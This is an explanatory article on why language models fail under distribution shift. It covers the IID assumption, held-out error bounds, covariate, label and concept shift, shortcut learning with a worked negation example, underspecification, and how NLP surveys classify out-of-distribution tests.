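# Generalisation of language models under distribution shift: why the IID assumption fails and what out-of-distribution benchmarks measure

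## What does the IID assumption say, and what does it guarantee?

Generalisation is a model's ability to do well on examples that were not in its training data. A spam filter, for example, is useful only if it recognises new spam. For a language model, which learns to predict and produce text from a very large collection of text, the new examples can be almost anything a user types.

Researchers have mostly measured generalisation by setting aside a random part of a set of examples, training the model on the rest, and counting its mistakes on the part they set aside. This practice rests on the IID ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that all training and test examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, describe such random splits as the normal practice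 in natural language processing (NLP) for decades. Models improved quickly on these splits, with scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, rising from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later.

However, the data a model is used on often differ from its training data. Any such difference is a distribution shift. Performance on the changed data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, and performance on data like the training data is called in-distribution (ID) performance. How well ID performance can estimate OOD performance depends on what the IID assumption guarantees.

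### Distribution, loss and risk

Suppose a program predicts whether the correct label y for a product review x is positive or negative. A distribution p(x, y) assigns a probability to every possible pair of review and label. It represents whatever process produces reviews and their labels, and nobody can write it down. It covers pairs rather than reviews alone because the text may not determine the label with certainty. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) give two reasons for this uncertainty in *Statistical Learning Theory*: labellers make mistakes, and some inputs belong sometimes to one class and sometimes to the other. For example, "Not bad for the price" could be positive or negative.

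A sample is a finite set of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) from p. A model f maps each review to a label, and a loss function ℓ puts a number on each error. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected risk of f, or simply its risk, is its average loss over the whole distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from p.

With the 0–1 loss, R(f) is the model's true error rate, and 1 − R(f) its true accuracy. Since p is unknown, nobody can compute R(f). The empirical risk, its average loss on the sample, is easy to compute:

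R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a set of candidate models, the one with the lowest R̂ on the training sample. For a neural network, the candidates are all possible settings of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each lowering the average loss a little, so in practice it approximates the minimum and may never reach it.

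A low R̂ on the training sample does not by itself imply a low R. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf show this with a classifier that memorises. In their example, x is a random number between 0 and 1, labelled −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upward. The classifier stores every training point with its label and answers +1 everywhere else. Its empirical risk is zero, so ERM may well select it, but it errs on half of all new points, which is no better than guessing. A review classifier could do the same by storing every training review with its label and answering "positive" to any new one.

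Learning theory deals with the memoriser by restricting the set of candidates, so that R̂ is close to R for all of them at once. For large neural networks, the resulting guarantees are too weak to use. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification*, from Dive into Deep Learning, estimates that they would require perhaps trillions of examples on tasks where networks typically generalise well from thousands. Practitioners therefore check generalisation after training, on data the model has not seen.

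### Two assumptions under one name

"Independent" and "identically distributed" are separate conditions, and language data can break either without the other.

Suppose a researcher picks 50 authors at random and takes 200 random sentences from each. The 10,000 sentences are identically distributed, because each is a random sentence from a random author. But sentences by the same author are not independent, because an author who uses a semicolon in one sentence is more likely to use one in another. The sample therefore holds less information than 10,000 independent sentences would.

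Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much less precise language model test scores are when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Treating all the questions as independent gave a standard error (the typical size of the average score's chance error) of 0.44 points, but accounting for the grouping raised it to 1.34. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent examples, the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same correction increased the standard error by only about 10%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that error bars of this general type, including the version for grouped questions, are unreliable on tests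 with fewer than a few hundred items.

The identical-distribution condition fails when the source of the data changes. For example, a program that sorts news articles by topic might be trained on articles from 2018 and tested on articles from 2020. Even if each year's articles are sampled independently, the word "lockdown" will have moved from stories about prisons and schools to stories about public health, and adding more articles from 2018 will not correct for this change.

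If a test set contains groups of related examples, its average score is still unbiased, but the error bars should be wider than a naive calculation gives. A change in distribution biases the score itself. Dependence can also cause bias when a random split puts related examples in both the training and test sets. If the 10,000 sentences above are split at random, nearly every author appears in both sets, so the test measures performance on familiar authors. Measuring performance on new authors requires holding out all the sentences by some authors.

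### Why a held-out test set works

Under the IID assumption, the examples in a random held-out test set come from p, just like the training examples. The model had no contact with the test examples, so it can be treated as a fixed function when it is tested on them, and memorising the training examples doesn't help it. Each test answer is then wrong with probability R(f), independently of the others, so the number of errors follows the same distribution as the number of heads in tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R(f).

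Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, bounds how far such a count can stray. For a fixed model and n independent test examples,

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

The left side is the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by ε or more. Setting the right side to 0.05 gives the margin for 95% confidence, ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With n = 10,000 test examples, ε is about 0.0136, so a model that scores 90% has a true accuracy between about 88.6% and 91.4%, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.3 points, and with 100 it is 13.6.

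The bound holds regardless of the shape of p, the size of the model or the way it was trained, but it is conservative. Dive into Deep Learning compares it with the usual bell-curve approximation, on which 10,000 examples give a margin of one point even in the least favourable case, a model that is right half the time. For the same margin, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 examples to rule out an error in one direction and about 18,400 to rule out errors in both.

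The guarantee applies only to a fixed model, meaning one chosen without looking at the test set. A team that tests 20 models and reports the best has 20 chances of a lucky score. If it settled on all 20 before looking at the test set, it can correct for this by multiplying the right side of the inequality by 20, which widens the margin for 10,000 examples from 1.4 to about 1.8 points. If it designed each new model after seeing how the last one scored, even this correction fails, because information about the test set has leaked into the choice of model. This is called adaptive overfitting. The textbook suggests that the worst-case theory here may be too pessimistic, but still advises using a test set as rarely as possible.

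A more basic limit is that R(f) is an average over p alone. If the 10,000 examples are film reviews from one website, the margin of 1.4 points applies only to film reviews from that website. A million more reviews from the site would shrink the margin to almost nothing but would still guarantee nothing about tweets, or about reviews on the same site five years later. Random splitting ensures that the test set resembles the pool of collected data, but it does not make the pool resemble the data on which people will use the model. An average also does not show how errors are spread. A model can score 95% and still fail on every review in a dialect that makes up 5% of the pool.

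### Covariate, label and concept shift

To describe how a distribution changes, it helps to break it into factors. Any joint distribution factorises in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y∣x) = p(y) · p(x∣y).

Here p(x) is the frequency of each input, p(y∣x) is the probability of each answer given an input, p(y) is the overall frequency of each answer, and p(x∣y) is the probability of each input given an answer. Each standard kind of shift changes one factor in p(x)p(y∣x) or p(y)p(x∣y) and keeps the other fixed.

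| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example with reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y∣x) | Training reviews have sentences like "The plot is superb"; new ones have "plot absolutely slaps". Both are positive wherever they occur. |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x∣y) | "I want a refund" is typical of negative reviews before and after, but a faulty batch raises the share of negative reviews from 10% to 40%. |
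| Concept shift | p(y∣x) | p(x) | "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. |

The mascara example comes from Hupkes and colleagues. Like most real cases, it is not entirely pure, because reviews of mascara and software also differ in vocabulary. Michel's doctoral thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), gives a more serious example. Some slurs are abusive when outsiders use them but not within the communities that have reclaimed them, so the same sentence can be toxic or harmless depending on the speaker, whom the classifier's input does not identify.

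Label shift can change the best prediction for a sentence even if people write positive and negative reviews the same way as before. Suppose "It's okay" makes up 2% of positive reviews and 4% of negative ones. If half of all reviews are positive, a review that reads "It's okay" is positive with probability 1/3, so the best guess is negative. If 90% of all reviews are positive, Bayes' rule gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.004), or about 82%, so the best guess is positive. This cannot happen for sentences with only one possible label. In that case, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out, a single change in the data can count as both covariate shift and label shift.

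These definitions matter because generalising under shift requires some assumption about what stays fixed. If every label could flip while the inputs stayed the same, no method could use the inputs alone to detect the change or adapt to it.

"Label shift" has two meanings in the literature. Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in p(y∣x) with p(x) fixed, which they note other authors call concept shift, as the table above does. Michel's thesis and *Dive into Deep Learning* use it for a change in p(y), which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls "prior probability shift". From here on, label shift means a change in p(y), and concept shift means a change in p(y∣x).

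### The several distributions behind one language model

The review classifier has one training distribution, so "out of distribution" has a plain meaning. But a modern language model is trained in several stages, each on different data. Few developers publish all of this data. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the following sequence for the version that reasons before it answers. A token is a word or a piece of one.

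| Stage | What the model learns from | Data in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Running text, in which it predicts each next token | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled sources, including academic PDFs |
| Midtraining | The same task on a smaller, chosen set | 100 billion tokens, selected to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering |
| Long-context extension | The same task with much longer documents | 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size |
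| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with example answers to reproduce | Synthetic examples with long written-out reasoning |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | Contrasting answers chosen for the purpose |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Its own answers, which a scoring procedure rates | Difficult prompts in areas such as mathematics, code and general chat |

Pretraining and SFT are both close to ERM, because they lower the average loss over a fixed collection of text. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In RL, the prompts come from a fixed collection, but the model generates the answers. Those answers change somewhat after each update, so the distribution of training examples shifts during training.

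After training, a user prompts the model by typing a request, which does not change the model's parameters. The user may include a few solved examples in the prompt for the model to imitate, which is called in-context learning. The examples and the request come from yet another distribution, the distribution of what people ask.

A test can be in-distribution for one training stage and out-of-distribution for another. For example, a model's pretraining text may contain plenty of Finnish while its fine-tuning examples are all in English. A question in Finnish is then out-of-distribution for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. If the model answers it well, it has generalised beyond its fine-tuning data, but not to an unknown language. Testing the model on 10,000 randomly held-out fine-tuning examples would guarantee an estimate of its accuracy to within 1.4 points on English questions of the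 same kind, but would guarantee nothing about its accuracy on Finnish ones.

Telling these cases apart requires access to the data from every training stage. Ettinger and colleagues observe that the leading open work on RL had until then started from models whose developers had not disclosed their pretraining or midtraining data, so outsiders could not check whether that data already included the test questions.

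## Why can a model that does well on held-out data fail when the data shift?

Neither empirical risk minimisation (ERM) nor testing on held-out data checks why a model's answers are right. A model can therefore score well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not part of the task.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence relates to another. Negation words such as "not" are associated with contradictions in sentences that crowdworkers write, but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

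### A worked example

Suppose a model must decide whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first, and half of all pairs are contradictions. It can use two features. The shortcut is the presence of a negation word, which appears in 95% of contradictions and 5% of other pairs, so it predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. The meaning-based feature is a rough comparison of what the two sentences claim, which is right for 85% of pairs in each class. (These numbers are invented.) The features are independent given the label, so within each class the comparison is right equally often with and without a negation word.

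| Which feature gives the right answer | Share of training pairs | Share of pairs after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80.75% | 17% |
| Only the shortcut | 14.25% | 3% |
| Only the meaning | 4.25% | 68% |
| Neither | 0.75% | 12% |

The two features conflict in 18.5% of the training pairs, and the shortcut is right in 77% of those. When they agree, their shared answer is right 99% of the time. The best rule on this distribution therefore always gives the shortcut's answer, and it scores 95%, against 85% for a rule that uses meaning alone.

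Now suppose the model is tested on pairs from another source, where the shortcut agrees with the label only 20% of the time. For example, "The shop is open" and "The shop is closed" contradict each other without a negation word, while "The shop opens at nine" and "The shop never opens before nine" are compatible even though the second contains "never". The shortcut rule scores 20% on these pairs, but the meaning-based rule still scores 85% because the link between meaning and label has not changed. A held-out test on the old data would have ranked the shortcut rule higher, even though it does worse on the new data.

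This is not a pure case of covariate, label or concept shift, because both the inputs and the right answer for a given input change. Conflicts between the features rise from 18.5% to 71% of pairs. When a pair has a negation word but the meanings seem compatible, the probability of a contradiction falls from 77% to 4%.

More data from the old distribution makes matters slightly worse, because it makes ERM more likely to select the shortcut rule. In about 8% of samples of 20 training pairs, the meaning-based rule makes fewer errors than the shortcut rule by luck, and ERM would then select the meaning-based rule. With 200 pairs, this happens in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

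Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, tested a setup similar to this example on six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was an added sentence giving someone's opinion of the solution. In the other, the models judged from a biography whether a person was an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender. The classes were balanced, the shortcut's strength in the fine-tuning data was 95%, and the test data reversed the association between the shortcut and the correct answer.

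The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The fine-tuned models averaged 0.062 on maths and 0.271 on occupations, so they ranked most pairs backwards. Fine-tuning on data without the association gave 0.688 on maths and 0.938 on occupations. Without fine-tuning, the models scored 0.113 on maths, which suggests that their earlier training had already taught them to go along with a stated opinion.

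Matton and colleagues also derive why this happens. If the two features are independent given the label, each one multiplies the odds of an answer by its own factor. In the worked example, a negation word multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 19 (0.95/0.05), and an apparent conflict in meaning multiplies them by about 5.7 (0.85/0.15). After the shift, the correct factor for the negation word is 1/4, but the trained model still uses 19.

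### Models that fit equally well and differ elsewhere

In the worked example, the shortcut is the best predictor of the label on the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure. It cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried medical judgement that the image itself might lack, so the most accurate model on the training distribution had to use them. The marks would be missing when the network was used on lesions no doctor had yet examined.

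D'Amour and colleagues mainly study a different failure, in which a training pipeline is "underspecified" because it can return many models with about the same held-out performance. Which model it returns then depends on choices that the held-out score doesn't reflect. Suppose, for example, that negation and meaning both predicted the right label for every training pair. A model relying on either one would score 100% on any held-out test, and nothing in the data would favour one over the other. After a shift, one model might score 20% and the other 100%.

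"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses a standard epidemic model to show how settings that fit the same data can give different predictions. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts can be used to estimate little else. This rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both settings fit the early counts equally well. But the first leads to a peak at which 30% of the population is infected at once, and the second to a peak below 5%. A program that fits the model to the early counts will return one or the other depending on its starting values.

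A structural failure should produce the same defect in all models trained in the same way, whereas an underspecified pipeline should produce models that differ from one another on shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in every application they examined, including language models whose training runs differed only in the random seed. In one application, they built 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genetic data about equally well for British people. The models' ranking on British test data had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people of other backgrounds.

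Giving up the shortcut in the worked example lowers ID accuracy by 10 points. In an underspecified pipeline, switching to a model that generalises better may not lower ID accuracy at all, but the usual test can't identify that model.

A related open question is how training one behaviour changes the others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three language models towards one of 24 traits at a time and measured the rest. When they used SFT, with 50 demonstrations per trait, the side effects were similar across models (a correlation of 0.71). SFT and RL towards the same trait had less similar side effects (0.42), but they ran each combination only once, so chance may account for part of this difference. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, SFT on cooperative answers made all three models more willing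 to comply with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of the side effects of SFT correlated with the measured ones at only about 0.35.

### Why training often arrives at the shortcut

When two rules fit the training data equally well, the one a model learns depends on its inductive bias, the sum of the assumptions built into its architecture, training data, loss function and training procedure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved. It had learned to use location, although it could have classified the training pictures equally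 well by shape or, because the moons were smaller, by counting white pixels. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same detectors everywhere in an image.

Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort decision rules into nested sets. Of all possible rules, some fit the training data. Some of these also work on held-out data from the same distribution, and only some of those keep working when the distribution changes. In shortcut learning, the model learns a rule that works on the held-out data but fails when the distribution changes. This can happen to a model that has not overfitted in the usual sense.

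One reason is that a model learns little from examples it already classifies correctly with high confidence. With the usual loss for two classes, the correction from each example is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. The correction is 0.5 when the model is undecided and 0.01 when it is 99% sure of the right answer. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once a shortcut accounts for most examples, those examples provide little further signal for learning the intended features. The model then tends to overfit the few examples that the shortcut doesn't fit.

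The exceptions can instead push a model towards the real rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), small transformers (the type of network behind language models) had to determine whether the sum of a list of integers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. When the shortcut agreed with the answer half the time, and so was useless, none of the two-layer models learned to generalise. When it agreed 90% of the time, 77% of them did. The proposed explanation is that once the model gets the easy examples right using the shortcut, the remaining errors dominate the corrections and push it towards the real rule. Single-layer models showed the reverse pattern and got stuck on the shortcut. The result also depends on the real rule always being right, so that it can account for every exception, unlike the meaning-based feature in the worked example, which is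 wrong more often than the shortcut.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, collecting more data of the same kind rarely removes shortcuts, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities. Cows usually stand on grass, so most new photographs of cows will also show grass.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Learning theory can say something about the new distribution if it has some connection to the old one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result. Call the training distribution the source S and the new one the target T. For two-class tasks and any model f from a set of candidates,

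R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

R_S(f) is the model's error on the source, which a held-out test can estimate. The term ½ d(S, T) measures the distance between the two input distributions as the largest change, from source to target, in how often any two candidate models disagree. Estimating it requires only unlabelled inputs from both distributions, though the full theorem adds a margin for the finite sample. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single candidate achieves.

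The proof compares f with the candidate f* that achieves this lowest total. On the target, f can be wrong only where it disagrees with f* or where f* is wrong. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

In the worked example, the candidates are all the rules that use the two features. The shortcut rule has a source error of 0.05. Disagreement between the shortcut rule and the meaning-based rule changes more than for any other pair, rising from 0.185 on the source to 0.71 on the target, so ½ d is 0.525. The meaning-based rule has the lowest combined error, with 0.15 on each distribution, so λ is 0.30. The bound on the shortcut rule's target error is therefore 0.05 + 0.525 + 0.30 = 0.875, and its true target error is 0.80.

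For the meaning-based rule, however, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.975, although its true target error is only 0.15. The distance and λ are the same for every candidate, so the model with the lowest bound is the one with the lowest source error, which is again the shortcut rule. The bound therefore puts an upper limit on target error but doesn't help in picking the model that generalises.

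If λ is large, no candidate does well on both distributions, so training on the source alone cannot be expected to find a good one for the target. The clearest case is a pure concept shift that flips every label. The distance is then zero, but any model's source and target errors add up to 1, so λ is 1. Estimating λ requires labels from the target, which are usually unavailable. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a case in which a model has a small source error and its internal features look alike in both domains, yet it fails on the target.

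The bound is also too pessimistic for large networks. A richer set of candidates has more ways for two of them to disagree, which makes the distance larger. However, *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that practitioners repeatedly find that larger networks do better under shift, and that existing theory did not explain why.

### Inputs outside the old support

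The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. If the new inputs are all outside the old support, a flexible set of candidate models will contain two that agree on every old input and disagree on every new one. Half the distance is then 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) use sin(x) to demonstrate the problem in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. Between −π and π, a polynomial of degree 9 can stay within about 1% of sin(x). Beyond π, the sine wave keeps repeating while the polynomial grows without bound. A network trained on sin(x) in the first interval had an error of 0.3% there, but between π and 3π its average error was 156% of the average size of the true values. When the researchers gave the same kind of network sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x, its error was 0.3% in both intervals.

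The second network did well because its inputs encoded the assumption that the function repeats. If the true function had been the polynomial, this network's predictions would have been off by 99.8%. Both networks fitted the training interval equally well, so the data there could not show which one to trust. Noise makes the choice harder. If two candidate functions typically differ by 0.001 inside the training interval and the measurements have noise of typical size 1, Aguilar and colleagues' result implies that no test on 10,000 measurements can guarantee picking the right one more than 52% of the time. More measurements would separate these two functions, but other pairs differ by even less. A few measurements from just outside the interval can be far more useful.

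A model can fail even under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, because the training data may not reveal the right answers for the new inputs. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that covariate shift does not guarantee successful learning even if we also assume either that the two input distributions are similar or that some model does well on both distributions. This holds for every algorithm that has no labels from the new distribution, including those that reweight the training examples to resemble the new inputs.

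### What has to stay fixed

The general reason is that training data alone don't determine the labels of inputs they don't contain. For every possible world that fits the training data and gives an unseen input a positive label, there is another that fits the same data and gives it a negative label. Averaged over all such worlds, every method is right half the time on unseen inputs. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf stress that it no longer applies once the set of possible worlds is restricted. Modest restrictions are enough for generalisation under the IID assumption, but they may not be under distribution shift. For example, a sine and a polynomial can both be smooth and simple and nearly agree over the training range, yet diverge outside it.

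Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls the problem "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand". He argues that a useful assumption must hold approximately in real problems and be strong enough for an algorithm to benefit from it. No method generalises to every shift, so a claim that a model is robust is incomplete without a description of the shifts it covers, or at least of what they leave unchanged.

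In language, choosing what to hold fixed takes knowledge of the subject. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that almost any single feature of a text will correlate with the label to some degree, so correlation alone cannot be used to identify the features that threaten robustness. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many features that invite shortcuts also affect the true label, so simply requiring a model to ignore them would not work. Negation is a likely example, since a model that ignored "not" would avoid the shortcut in the worked example but misread many sentences.

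These results concern the worst case, and real shifts are seldom that severe, since the meanings of words don't change at random from one collection of text to the next. Ben-David and colleagues expected adaptation to work in language because parts of speech, sentence structure and the expression of sentiment are largely stable across kinds of text. For example, reviews of kettles and reviews of novels use different vocabularies, but "disappointing" is negative in both. This stability keeps λ small in the bound, and it is why models often generalise to text unlike their training data.

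But structure in the shift helps a model only if the model uses it. The shift in the worked example is highly structured, since only the shortcut's relation to the label changes, yet ERM still selects the rule that fails. Matton and colleagues show that the right assumption can help. Their simplest method makes a version of each test example with each value of the shortcut, then averages the model's predictions over those versions. In the worked example, this would give 85% whatever happened to the negation words. On their reversed tests, it raised AUROC from 0.062 to 0.700 for maths and from 0.271 to 0.913 for occupations, without labels from the new distribution. But the user must already know what the shortcut is and be able to change it without disturbing the rest of the text.

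## What do researchers mean by "out of distribution" in language?

Most surveys define test data as out of distribution (OOD) if their distribution differs from that of the training data, or p_train(x, y) ≠ p_test(x, y). Taken literally, this covers almost any two collections of text gathered separately. Even reviews written on Mondays and reviews written on Tuesdays have slightly different distributions. The definition doesn't specify how large the difference must be or what kind counts, so two papers can both report "OOD accuracy" and measure unrelated things.

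### Five questions to ask about a test

*A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (Hupkes et al., Nature Machine Intelligence, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to sort these tests. It classifies experiments on five axes, which the table below applies to HANS, a test for natural language inference. McCoy and colleagues (2019) used templates to write the HANS sentence pairs, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but often doesn't follow from it. For example, "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". A model that takes shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other gets such pairs wrong.

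| Axis | Possible values | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: why run the test? | Practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness | Intrinsic |
| Type: what should the model generalise to? | Six types, listed below | Robustness |
| Kind of shift: what changes in p(x, y)? | Covariate, concept, full (both at once), multiple, assumed | Covariate |
| Source: where do the data come from? | Natural collections; one natural collection split artificially; natural data on one side and generated data on the other; generated data only | Natural training data, generated test data |
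| Locus: between which stages does the shift lie? | Training and test; fine-tuning and test; pretraining and further training; pretraining and test; several of these | Fine-tuning and test |

Hupkes and colleagues themselves place HANS on the three middle axes. The other two entries follow from how researchers usually use it. They fine-tune a pretrained model on pairs written by crowdworkers, then run it on HANS to see whether it has learned inference or only a shortcut, so the motivation is intrinsic. If the motivation were practical, they would test where people can safely use the model. If it were cognitive, they would test whether the model generalises as humans do, and if it were fairness, whether it works equally well for different groups of people.

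The six types of generalisation are:

- Compositional: combining known parts in new ways, such as understanding "jump twice" after learning "jump" and "walk twice".
- Structural: handling new grammatical forms, regardless of meaning, such as giving the past tense of an invented verb.
- Across tasks: doing a task other than the ones in training.
- Across languages: for example, fine-tuning on labelled English text and testing on Japanese.
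- Across domains: for example, training a translation system on edited text and testing it on comments from an internet forum. The survey concedes that "domain" has no precise definition. It usually means a collection of texts with its own topics or style.
- Robustness: solving the task without the shortcuts that the training data happen to offer.

The kind of shift depends partly on what counts as the input. In the earlier example of "It doesn't run", moving from software to mascara is a concept shift. If the researcher adds the product to the text, as in "Mascara review: it doesn't run", the two inputs are no longer the same and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. Prompts do this for whole tasks, because a text that needs different answers in two tasks comes with a different instruction in each. Hupkes and colleagues note that researchers rarely test models directly on a pure concept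 shift. If the same input has contradictory answers in training and testing, it is unclear what would count as good generalisation.

### Common tests, rare tests and assumed shifts

The preprint of the survey covers 449 papers with 619 experiments, and the published version covers more than 700 experiments. The papers come from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, and have a form of "generalise" or "generalisation" in their title or abstract. In the preprint's count, tests across domains were the most common, at over 30%, and structural and cross-lingual tests were the rarest. Only 3% of experiments were motivated by fairness. Nearly half used naturally occurring shifts, and 11% used only generated data. The vast majority studied covariate shift, and most looked at shifts between training (or fine-tuning) and test data, without considering pretraining.

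Some of these shares reflect the search terms. For instance, papers on cross-lingual generalisation often call it "transfer", so the search would have missed them. Even so, Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the field's focus on English explains much of the shortage of such papers.

The survey also found mismatches between what researchers wanted to know and what they tested. Experiments on compositional generalisation mostly used generated data, even though their most common stated motivation was practical. Across all types of generalisation, more than 20% of the practically motivated experiments used artificial splits or fully generated data. The survey found very few studies that had examined whether such results carry over to natural text.

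"Assumed shift" covers experiments in which researchers say they are testing generalisation but neither check how the test data differ from the training data nor cite earlier work that did. Sometimes the shift is plausible on general linguistic grounds. In other cases, the researchers have no access to the training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, includes several meant to measure generalisation, but the developers of the models tested on it had not released their training data. In others, the researchers had the data but published no extensive analysis, as with the original papers on the language models GPT-3 and PaLM.

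The share of assumed shifts rose over the five years before the preprint. Most occurred where researchers tested a pretrained model without fine-tuning it first. Hupkes and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to ever larger training corpora, many not public, and call it a move in the wrong direction. An assumed shift may well be real, but if nobody has checked, a high score could reflect either generalisation or familiarity with the test material.

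They point to experiments on people as a possible way forward. A psychologist cannot control what an adult has heard, but can ask for the plural of an invented word such as "wug" and be almost certain that the person has never had to form it. This precaution is weaker for a language model, because its training data may include the published test words.

### Describing the shift by its features

In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead examine which features of the text have shifted. They aim to unite three lines of research that had developed separately. Work on domain generalisation tests models on new kinds of text, and work on dataset bias tests them on data without the usual shortcuts. Work on adversarial robustness searches for small edits, meant to preserve a text's meaning, that make the model fail.

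In this scheme, a feature s is relevant to the task if its frequency depends on the label, so that p(s∣y) ≠ p(s), and irrelevant otherwise. In the true distribution of the task, semantic features are relevant and background features, such as writing style, are irrelevant. A biased feature is relevant in the training data but irrelevant in the true distribution, which makes it a shortcut.

Each line of research can involve shifts in several of these features. Moving from film reviews to tweets changes both the style, which is a background feature, and the words that express sentiment, which are semantic features. A misspelling can destroy a semantic feature by turning "wonderful" into a string absent from the model's training data, while a paraphrase in another style changes background features. Attacks that use the model's gradients to choose edits tend to alter biased features, because the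 gradients reveal which features the model relies on.

This helps explain why, as Li and colleagues report, a method that improves one kind of OOD performance sometimes makes another worse. It also makes individual tests harder to interpret. For example, the HANS templates break the link between shared words and the label, but they also produce sentence structures unlike those in the training data, which is a background shift. A low score on HANS does not by itself show which change caused the errors.

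Li and colleagues treat all three lines as covariate shift. In the previous section's worked example, the right answer for a given input did change, but that input consisted of only two features. If the input is the full text, "The shop is open" and "The shop is closed" contradict each other in both distributions, and only the frequency of such pairs changes. A covariate shift in the text can therefore be a concept shift in the features that a model extracts from it.

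The scheme's weak point is that nobody can sample from the "true distribution". Eisenstein's result that almost any single feature of a text correlates with the label to some degree also implies that few features are strictly irrelevant. In practice, researchers have to decide which features belong to the task, and the formulas reflect that decision.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, warn that the high accuracy of language models may be inflated because they are sensitive to systematic biases. Comparing two collections of text can show that they differ, but whether a bias misleads a model also depends on what the model has learned. A single test can combine an ordinary difference in the text with a shortcut that stops working. Newspaper text, for example, has a different vocabulary from sentences written by crowdworkers,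 and it also lacks their pattern of using negation for contradictions.

### A definition that guarantees failure

Yang and colleagues define OOD data by a difference in distribution, as most surveys do. Defining it by results, so that a case is OOD if the model performs significantly worse on it than on ID data, would be circular. "Models fail out of distribution" would be true by definition, and for a model that generalised perfectly, there would be no OOD data on which to measure its accuracy.

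Under this definition, whether a test is OOD also depends on the model. In the worked example, the shortcut rule fell from 95% to 20% on the new pairs, while the meaning-based rule scored 85% on both sets. The same new pairs would therefore be OOD for the first rule and ID for the second. The two rules could then never be compared on OOD data, which is the comparison that matters most.

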